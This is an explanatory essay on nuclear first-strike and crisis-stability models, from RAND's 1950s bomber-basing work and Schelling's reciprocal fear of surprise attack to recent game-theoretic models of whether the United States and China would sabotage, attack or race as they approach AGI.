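# First-strike and crisis-stability models applied to rival states approaching AGI

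## Vulnerable bombers and the origins of crisis stability

First-strike and crisis-stability models are methods for working out when two hostile states, each able to do the other terrible harm, have reason to attack first. American strategists developed them in the 1950s for nuclear-armed bombers and missiles. Since 2025 analysts have applied them to the United States and China as the two approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), asking whether a state that sees its rival near a decisive lead in AI would sabotage or attack the rival's AI projects.

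AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The worry is that whoever builds such systems first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. A government that believed this of its rival might consider a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces, or in this case its AI projects, before they can be used. Whether such an attack makes sense depends on how the losses expected from striking compare with those expected from waiting. Some of the first people to put figures on those losses were studying where the US Air Force should keep its bombers.

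### The basing study

RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force, began the study in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff and finished its first phase in 1953. The Air Force then expected to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers by 1956, counting the reconnaissance version, and some 300 of the larger B-36s. In peacetime, most would be stationed at 30 bases in the United States. Once war began, the medium bombers would fight from about 70 overseas bases.

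Distance was the reason for this plan. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) put the B-47's combat radius without refuelling at 1,750 nautical miles, while Soviet industrial targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the American bases. Tankers could close the gap, but extending the radius to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the bombing system, and extending it to 5,200 miles raised the cost to ten times the original. Distance alone therefore favoured the bases closest to the Soviet Union.

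But the enemy was then equally close to the base. Earlier planning had treated the bombers mainly as a means of attack; Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues asked how many would survive a Soviet attack. They assumed that the Soviet Union would commit 120 atomic bombs. A single mass raid on the American bases, against the defences planned for 1956, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on the ground. If warning came early enough for crews to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 per cent. Bombers overseas were more vulnerable, because five-sixths of the projected bases there lay within 100 miles of the sea, open to attack from submarines, and warning would come too late for the aircraft to leave. A small number of bombs would destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States.

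These estimates concerned a Soviet force that did not yet exist, and the analysts said they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would have in 1956, so they ran the calculation for a range of bomb numbers and delivery rates. The ranking of the base systems mattered more to them than any single percentage.

They compared four ways of operating bombers: from advanced overseas bases, from overseas bases somewhat further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, and from the United States with refuelling stops on the ground abroad. The last performed best. A bomber that lands abroad only to refuel spends a small fraction of its time there, so an attack on the airfield will usually miss it. Refuelling entirely in the air also avoided the exposed airfields, but a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost more than three times as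 much.

For the home bases, they recommended evacuating the aircraft quickly. Unidentified aircraft on the radar should trigger an evacuation automatically, at a threshold low enough to give the crews practice two or three times a year. Evacuation should also be separate from deployment for attack and take priority over it. This meant that the bombers could leave danger without setting off for war. Spreading the aircraft over many more airfields was a poor substitute, since the enemy could target each new airfield with another bomb.

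The Air Force was already moving this way, and in the early 1950s it recalled many of its bombers to the United States. The solution did not last long because it relied on hours of warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) pointed out in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that an intercontinental missile would arrive with essentially no warning. They wrote that the defences planned for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against such a weapon.

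### Why owning bombers was not deterrence

By 1958 most Western politicians and commentators believed that nuclear weapons had made a great war all but impossible, because each side could destroy the other and so neither would dare to start one. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which reached a wide public through *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, argued that this view confused the ability to start a war with the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A country could have plenty of weapons but very few that would still work after an enemy struck first. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote, and the size of a country's peacetime force was a poor measure of that ability.

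Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could hold off a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, because only a madman would risk ten hydrogen bombs. Rovere assumed the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater opening underneath them. Even then, he calculated, a given bomber had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

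A peacetime force had to clear six obstacles to complete a retaliatory strike, and surviving an attack was only one of them. An intelligent enemy would choose his attack and defences to exploit whichever obstacle was hardest for the force to clear.

| What a retaliating force must do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost | Accidents, false alarms and expense, especially for forces in the air or on the roads |
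| Survive the enemy's attack | Bombers on the ground do badly against missiles, and worst against missiles fired from the sea |
| Make the decision to retaliate and pass it on | The enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most American bombers still needed tankers or some use of foreign airfields |
| Get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Small missiles have little room for decoys and jamming equipment |
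| Destroy the target in spite of shelters | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unprotected city of 900,000; with good shelters it would take about 60 |

Each popular remedy was only a partial solution. Dispersal was too expensive to remove the attacker's advantage. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps 16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better. Hardening, which meant putting aircraft and missiles under concrete, worked only while enemy missiles were too inaccurate to land on top of the shelter. Warning gave the defender time against bombers but almost none against missiles. The Air Force also could not simply keep its aircraft in the air. In 1956 the average bomber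 flew 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready at any moment.

Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile looked much better, because the enemy would not know where to aim. Wohlstetter agreed that they were good at surviving, but he doubted that orders would reach them reliably in a war, and their missiles were too light and inaccurate to do well against shelters. He wanted a mix of weapons and protective measures, continually revised. Keeping forces alert, scattered and mobile made a deliberate Soviet attack less attractive but increased the chance that somebody would start a war by mistake. He therefore approved of the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers launched on an uncertain warning turned back unless they received a definite order to go on.

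Weapons that are both powerful and exposed create another danger. The United States was then preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and apparently without bomb-proof shelters. These missiles probably would not survive to retaliate, but they would be very effective in a surprise attack, so a Soviet planner could easily conclude that this was their purpose. Their owner would also face use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use a force early because the enemy may destroy it first. If both superpowers had only such forces, Wohlstetter wrote, they would be like two gunfighters in a Western, and their only reasonable hope of survival would be to shoot first.

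His view that Soviet leaders might, in a desperate moment, accept heavy losses as the lesser evil is more open to doubt than the rest of his case. He observed that the country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. Calculations of fuel loads and blast pressures cannot settle what losses leaders would accept, but his point about vulnerability does not depend on that judgement.

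### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter had mostly imagined an aggressor who wants to attack if he can get away with it. The economist Thomas Schelling considered how two states might go to war although neither wanted to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to model how the fear of being attacked could by itself cause a war. The fuller version, in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with the example of a burglary.

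Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If the man who fires first has the advantage, a small temptation on each side might grow with every round of reasoning until both fire. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to two people who reason correctly.

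He first gave each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at the same moment is worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Since peace is worth more than even a successful surprise attack, neither side has any basic reason for war. He then added a known chance that each side will attack anyway, through accident, madness or a preference the other has misjudged. If that chance is 0.2 for both sides, a policy of holding back is worth 0.64 and a policy of attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 0.8, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The better policy switches from holding back to attacking when the chance rises above 0.5.

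He was surprised to find no spiral. As long as both sides know the two probabilities, their fears do not compound. Either the basic danger from one side is large enough to justify an attack by the other, in which case both attack at once, or it is too small and further layers of suspicion add nothing. If the burglar and the householder both know that neither has quite enough reason to shoot, each also knows that the other has no cause to shoot in self-defence.

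Schelling found the spiral when he stopped assuming that both sides see clearly and stay calm. A frightened man is more likely to fire without meaning to, and his opponent, seeing this, becomes more frightened too. Warning systems create a similar problem for governments. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with any given equipment, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A government that becomes more worried about attack will reasonably order its forces to act on weaker evidence. This raises the risk that it will attack by mistake, and its rival, seeing the greater risk, lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling called this a multiplier, after the one in economics. The process stabilizes if each side reacts only weakly to the other, and keeps escalating if the reactions are strong.

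Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react a little more slowly. Such an agreement is hard to verify because inspectors can't observe how long a commander would wait for certainty in an emergency. Schelling therefore focused on making the forces less vulnerable, since each side can at least partly observe how vulnerable they are.

### Protecting the weapons

He concluded that measures against surprise attack should aim first at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people", which reversed the usual thinking about disarmament. The owner of a missile that can only destroy cities, and that the enemy cannot find, has no reason to hurry, because the missile can do the same damage later. An accurate missile that can destroy enemy missiles in their shelters loses most of its value once those missiles have been launched. If it is also easy to hit, its owner has a strong reason to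 use it at the first ambiguous alarm. The most horrible weapons could therefore be the most stabilising, and defences around a missile base could help stabilise a crisis even if the same defences would be nearly useless around Chicago.

Schelling applied this reasoning even to the US Navy's intensive work on detecting submarines. He thought the Navy had to do this work, if only to learn how to hide its own submarines, but that Americans should hope it failed. A Soviet leader who knew his submarines were safe would have one less reason to launch their missiles in a panic, which would make the United States safer too.

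Both men had in mind what strategists call a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Where both sides have it, the result should be crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains enough from striking first to do so in a crisis, even if it fears attack.

Openness offers only limited protection against surprise attack, and it can make some forces more vulnerable. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air, so that neither could prepare an attack unseen. But aerial photographs do not reveal what a missile crew intends, and when a force survives by hiding, inspections that locate it also show the enemy where to aim. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers, then the main American deterrent. He thought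 it was better for everyone that the Soviet Union did not know when this happened.

### An illustration with numbers

A simplified illustration reduces the argument to a single comparison. The figures are invented. A government in a crisis can either wait or strike. If it waits and no attack comes, the cost is 0. If it strikes first, the cost is *b*, which includes whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. If it waits and suffers a first strike, the cost is *c*. Let *p* be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the enemy will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *c*, and striking costs *b* for certain, so the government does better to strike when

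*p* > *b*/*c*.

Suppose the enemy's bombers are parked in rows on a few airfields. A first strike would destroy most of them, so *b* is only 20, while *c* is 100. The threshold is 20/100 = 0.2. A government that puts the chance of an attack at one in four will strike, even though it believes the enemy will probably do nothing.

Now suppose that the enemy moves its weapons into submarines. A first strike no longer prevents much of the retaliation, so *b* rises to 90. The harm from suffering an attack is still 100, so the threshold becomes 0.9, and the government has good reason to fire only if it thinks the probability of an attack is higher than that. The enemy has made both countries safer by protecting its own forces, which is why Schelling could welcome Soviet submarines.

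His own condition for stability compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from failing to attack when one should have. Here those losses are *b* and *c* − *b*, so his formula also gives *b*/*c*.

The same figures can illustrate the multiplier. Suppose each side starts with a 0.12 chance of attacking by mistake, below the threshold of 0.2. Each then loosens its own rules in response to the danger from the other, so that its chance of a mistaken attack becomes 0.12 plus half the chance it sees on the other side. After one round the chance is 0.18 on both sides, and after two it is 0.21, which is above the threshold. The process would level off at 0.24. If the threshold were 0.9, the same process would still make mistaken attacks more likely, but it would give neither government a reason to strike.

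### How later analysts measured it

In the late 1980s, RAND analysts made this comparison using estimates of the real arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. They considered this a more demanding test than deterrence. A force that can deter an attack in normal times may still look like a target or a threat in a crisis. They compared the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike.

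In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent and David Thaler made this comparison for both superpowers and built an index of first-strike stability from the ratio, which is *b*/*c* in the illustration. A ratio near 1 means that a country would suffer almost as much by striking first as by striking second, so it has little to gain from haste. A ratio near 0 means that striking first would spare it most of the damage.

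Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They also found that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the kinds of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. Schelling had made a similar point with a simple calculation. If one missile has an even chance of destroying another, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, an attacker needs a little over 200 missiles to prevent retaliation by a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. Larger forces on both sides make a successful first strike harder to achieve and to prepare in secret, so an agreement to cut them can make a crisis more dangerous unless it also makes the remaining weapons less vulnerable to attack.

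Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged the existing balance robust and concluded that a nationwide missile shield on either side would generally weaken it. The illustration suggests that this is because a shield unable to stop a full attack might well stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike, which lowers *b* for the side that goes first. Kent and Thaler allowed that a defence might be thin enough to do no harm and still good enough to stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country, but the first phase of the American programme seemed to them to exceed that level.

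In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell objected that all of this work focuses too narrowly on measuring the advantage of striking first. He analysed a class of games in which striking first brings a real advantage and yet the crisis is completely stable, and identified four general conditions that together guarantee this. He concluded that stability depends on the interaction of several factors, of which the first-strike advantage is only one. The objection also applies to the illustration, in which the government can only wait or strike. A real government can also offer terms or back down, and if either is less bad than war, a low *b*/*c* need not lead to an attack.

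The other weak point is *p*, the chance that an enemy is about to attack. Engineers can estimate how many missiles would survive a raid, but *p* is mainly a judgment made by a few frightened people. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, therefore studied the beliefs that could lead leaders to strike first, such as the belief that war is inevitable and imminent. A leader who is 95 per cent sure of an attack will strike even if the threshold is 0.9. Ordinary military precautions can strengthen such a belief. CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, notes that routine steps to prepare forces for a possible war may work against the political steps meant to prevent it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts generally treated crisis stability as a matter of first-strike incentives, which left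 out much of this problem.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

The models so far concern preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The householder who fires at the burglar acts preemptively. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to become much stronger later, though the rival is not about to attack. In the 1940s and 1950s, some Americans argued on these grounds for war on the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal.

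In the illustration, a state loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes, but a state considering preventive attack because a rival is overtaking it loses by waiting even if this year and the next are peaceful. It will have to face the rival later from a weaker position. The rival may sincerely promise restraint, but it cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

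Remedies for preemptive attack do not all work equally well against preventive attack. Good evidence that the enemy is not preparing to strike removes the case for preemption, but it does not address a government's worry about the balance of power five years from now. A secure second-strike capability discourages both kinds of attack while it lasts, because its owner can retaliate. To deter a preventive attack, however, the threat of retaliation has to outweigh everything the attacker expects to lose by falling behind, and that loss is very large if the attacker expects permanent subordination.

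Most fears about a race to AGI would motivate a preventive strike rather than a preemptive one. A data centre where a rival is training a new model is more like a half-built arsenal than a bomber ready to take off. A strike on it would be preemptive only if the attacker believed that the rival already had a system that could disarm the attacker and was about to use it.

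## The view that a race to AGI invites a first strike

Some analysts think a race to AGI is more dangerous than the nuclear standoff because protecting each side's current weapons does little to ease a state's fear of what its rival will soon be able to do.

### From bomber bases to data centres

Most parts of the nuclear models have a counterpart in an AGI race, though each works a little differently.

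| In the nuclear models | In an AGI race | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers on a known airfield | AI chips in a large data centre | Destroying the chips slows the rival's progress but leaves its nuclear weapons untouched |
| A surprise attack | A sudden jump in capability | The balance of power can shift before anyone fires |
| The force that survives to retaliate | Whatever the laggard has left, such as nuclear weapons, hackers and its own AI project | The laggard may doubt that these will still work after the jump |
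| Use-or-lose pressure | Pressure to deploy an unfinished system | The owner may switch on a dangerous system early |

Destroying a data centre, unlike destroying parked bombers, does not weaken the victim's ability to retaliate, so striking first remains dangerous. The attacker gains only if the strike keeps the rival from becoming much stronger later, so the motive is mainly preventive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance for this reason, and propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage.

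Hidden missile submarines could reassure both sides, but a hidden AI project might produce the means to disarm everyone else. Moving the project into a mountain makes it harder to destroy but also more alarming, and a rival that sees the digging begin may attack before the work is finished.

### Why a rising rival cannot buy peace

The theory behind this worry is older than the AGI debate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, noted that war destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agreed on their chances of winning could divide the prize in that proportion and both be better off. If one had an 80 per cent chance, the other could hand over about 80 per cent of the prize. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states still fight: each has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit credibly to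 keeping a bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind both preventive war and preemptive attack. Such a shift can make bargaining fail even between states that know everything about each other.

A small example with invented figures shows how. Two states are competing for a prize worth 1 in each period, say a year. A payoff that arrives a year later counts for 0.9 as much, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. The declining state would win a war today half the time, and the winner takes the whole stream. From next year on it would almost never win. Attacking now is therefore worth

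0.5 × 10 − cost of war = 5 − cost of war.

The rising state can offer this year's whole prize, worth 1, to keep the peace. It can also promise more in later years, but nothing will compel it to keep that promise once it is stronger, so its best believable offer is worth about 1. Attacking is worth 5 to the declining state, minus its losses from war. If those losses are 2, attacking is worth 3, so it attacks. If they are 4, it is indifferent. If they are 5, attacking is worth nothing, and even a poor peace is better.

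If the declining state and the rising state would each lose 2 by fighting, each can expect 3 from war. Both would prefer a steady transfer of 0.4 a year to the declining state, which would be worth 4 to it and leave its rival with 6. They fight because the declining state cannot believe the rising state's promise to keep making the transfer.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will slip only from 50 to 45 per cent by next year. If it waits, it can take this year's prize, worth 1, and keep the option of a war next year worth 2.5, or 2.25 today. Waiting is worth 3.25 and attacking now is worth 3, so it waits. If its chance will fall to 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 2.8 and it attacks. The dividing line is about 42 per cent. A rival can therefore keep the peace through yearly concessions if it pulls ahead gradually, but not if it gains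 too much in a single year.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by the researcher Oscar Delaney, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Private information is part of the problem, since satellites can show the size of a data centre but little about what runs inside it. Delaney considers the commitment problem worse. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Ordinarily a state that breaks a treaty loses trade and military partners, which makes its promises somewhat credible. A state with a decisive advantage would have little reason to fear those losses. In his view, if a rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave others alone, accepting its superintelligence would be far better than risking nuclear war. Without that guarantee, other states have a self-interested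 reason to attack before the rival develops it. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, though by the usual distinction it is preventive.

His estimate is a judgement, and readers of the essay disputed it. One who had investigated the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because almost none of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Another expected foreign governments to see superintelligence mostly as a benign commercial product whose military uses grew slowly. If the second reader is right, the two states in the example above would have no motive for war even if the power shift were eventually very large, because they could keep bargaining as it happened.

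*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models the commitment problem as a formal game. State A will soon have a decisive advantage, and State B does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive. A first sends a signal, B then decides whether to start a preventive war, and if B holds back, A decides whether to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest show that when the signal is a public promise with a penalty for breaking it, the promise prevents war only if the penalty is at least as large as everything an aggressive A would gain from dominance. If the penalty were smaller, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

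A restrained state cannot prove its intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance, either. In many crises such a sacrifice shows that a state is serious, because a bluffer would not make it. In a race to AGI, however, an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, so it will make the same sacrifice. Patell and Guest add that a sincere government can be replaced or change its mind as dominance comes within reach.

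Their game assumes that the advantage will arrive, which real governments could not know. Its payoffs still imply that a state in doubt does better to attack if the probability of being dominated is greater than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from domination. This threshold has the same form as *b*/*c* in the nuclear case, but the probability now concerns what the rival will do with power it does not yet have. Suppose the loss would be 30 from war and 100 from domination, which makes the threshold 0.3. For the rival to dominate, a decisive advantage must be possible, the rival must be on course to get it, and it must want to use it. If a government gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability of domination is about 0.22 and the government waits. Raising each estimate by only ten points, to 70 per cent, brings the probability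 to about 0.34, which is enough to make it attack.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks governments may have very little time to form such estimates. In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He writes that if a state believes its rival is close to an AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the perceived "imperative to strike first, even with incomplete information, could become overwhelming".

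Brundage also argues that the Cold War record is not reassuring. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing concepts such as mutually assured destruction, holding diplomatic and military talks, and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and because the same systems have commercial and military uses, each side may assume the worst about the other's progress. He wants common safety standards with verification, backed in extreme cases by a coalition's threat of military action. He admits that this can look close to the preemptive strike he fears, but says it differs because it responds to a violation of a well-defined rule, a distinction that may not reassure the targeted state.

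Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that the imperative would prevail. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's systems were visibly in an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Such an explosion would be the sudden shift that makes bargaining fail in the example.

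### Deploying first in spite of the danger

Fear of nuclear war helped restrain the superpowers, but the financial economist David Tan (2025) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of an AI disaster would not slow a race to AGI. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying a system before the rival does, and his model includes no attacks. The model is still relevant to first strikes because it describes what a trailing state might expect the leader to do.

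Two states are ready to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, including the one that held back. More time for safety research raises π. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large the catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, each state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second.

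Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and gets 0. A first strike then pays only if the prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy and *D* is the damage from retaliation. With invented values of *I* = 10 and π = 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Prize needed to deploy AGI first | Prize needed for deployment to break even | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike |
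|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,020 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the nuclear threshold from 120 to 1,020 but leaves the threshold for deploying AGI at 20. A secure second strike also raises the nuclear threshold, by lowering a first strike's chance of success. If π falls to 0.1 while *D* stays at 100, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises to 1,000.

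The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for general readers. In its comparison, nobody would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize for being first were control of the world.

The contrast between the two cases depends heavily on what Tan assumes the rival will do. In the nuclear benchmark, a state that waits can expect its rival to wait too. In the AGI race, a state that waits can expect its rival to deploy. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if one holds back. The threshold for deploying first then becomes

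(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *D* at 100, this gives 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 70 if the chance is even, and 120 if the rival is certain to wait. The size of the catastrophe has no effect only when the rival is certain to deploy. Tan's result is best read as describing a race in which each side has already stopped expecting the other to hold back. It does not explain how they came to stop expecting this, which was Schelling's question about the householder and the burglar.

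Tan's own discussion of monitoring fits this reading. If a state can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can slow down and work on safety. But if it learns from the same monitoring that the rival is nearly ready, it starts to sprint.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to deploy early, and that reason grows stronger the more it fears a disaster. Suppose *D* is 100 and a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 per cent chance. Its threshold for deploying first falls from 20 to 10. If *D* is 200, the threshold falls to zero.

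Tan does not consider an attack, but his payoffs suggest why a lagging state might launch one. The catastrophe may happen whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the choice between them and does not restrain deployment. An attack that stopped the rival would prevent it. With *D* at 100 and π at 0.5, a state that expects its rival to deploy faces an expected loss of 50 from accident alone. A reliable attack would therefore be worth making if the state's losses from the attack were below 50, even if it had no fear of domination. With *D* at 1,000, the threshold is 500.

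### Sabotage and acceleration

Philip Root's (2026) study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma in which each can sabotage the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In an example with payoffs invented for illustration, each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each state gains one point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end with 1 instead of 3. Root likewise finds that mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

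Root then adds features of the real contest one at a time. Destabilising "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough make the rivalry worse, and so does the option of a preemptive strike. Repeated play also makes it worse, even though it often gives players more reason to cooperate. In these models, only a growing common danger, from misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology, makes cooperation possible, in the form of support for nonproliferation.

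Another RAND study shows more exactly where the line between conflict and cooperation might fall. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious country racing against an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the greater danger. When the other country is cautious, accelerating pays if

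(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected gain from the better chance of being first. With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, it is 2. The payoffs below, calculated from these values, show what happens above and below that threshold.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate while the rival is cautious | 7 | 5 |
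| Cautious while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the harm from the extra danger is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 3, a country whose rival is cautious prefers to be cautious too, and both are better off if both are cautious. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating still yields 3, against 1 for caution. The rival has already created the danger, so the harm is the same whichever option the country chooses, as in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues find more room for cooperation because the countries in their model choose before either has committed to racing, and can avoid the extra danger if both hold back.

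Mutual caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and until then each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that *c* is 1, so that breaking away brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives in that round, and that each country settles on one pace for the whole race. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, mutual caution lasts only if it earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than breaking away would. The required difference rises to 1 at a 50 per cent chance and 9 at 90 per cent. Abraham and colleagues also show that the threat of permanent acceleration if either country cheats can sustain caution when AGI is far off and caution is more profitable in the meantime. That threat requires reliable ways of detecting cheating, and it is a weaker deterrent when the game is about to end.

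### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest can lead a state to choose a moratorium on superintelligence instead of racing, and models when it would. In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by an amount *C*, which can exceed the whole value of winning. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that draws on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win.

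They derive two thresholds for each state. Let *L* be its chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and let *B* measure the boost in speed from racing.

- It pauses if its rival pauses when *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^−*B*)*L* − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*L* − 1.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with *B* at 1.5, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. They separate three of the model's four "strategic worlds." If the loss from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If the loss would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, the states are in Trust, where each will pause if it believes the other will. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause regardless.

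The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races, since it will probably win anyway and does not want to cause a disaster. The laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. Two equal rivals facing the same danger would be in the world of Trust, so a clear lead can make a pause harder to keep.

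Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments then created. Tan observes that the race between the United States and China sped up just as the experts were warning of it. Public statements are weak evidence of the losses a government would accept to stay ahead.

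The moratorium in the equations is also milder than a halt to development. When both states pause, one of them still wins and the loser still forfeits *W*, so "pausing" means building superintelligence with the greatest care. In the Subversion example, a laggard that agreed to pause would have a 12 per cent chance of winning and would otherwise expect to be subordinated. The model does not include an option to attack, but a real government would have one. A moratorium that only made the leader's victory safer would leave the commitment problem unsolved.

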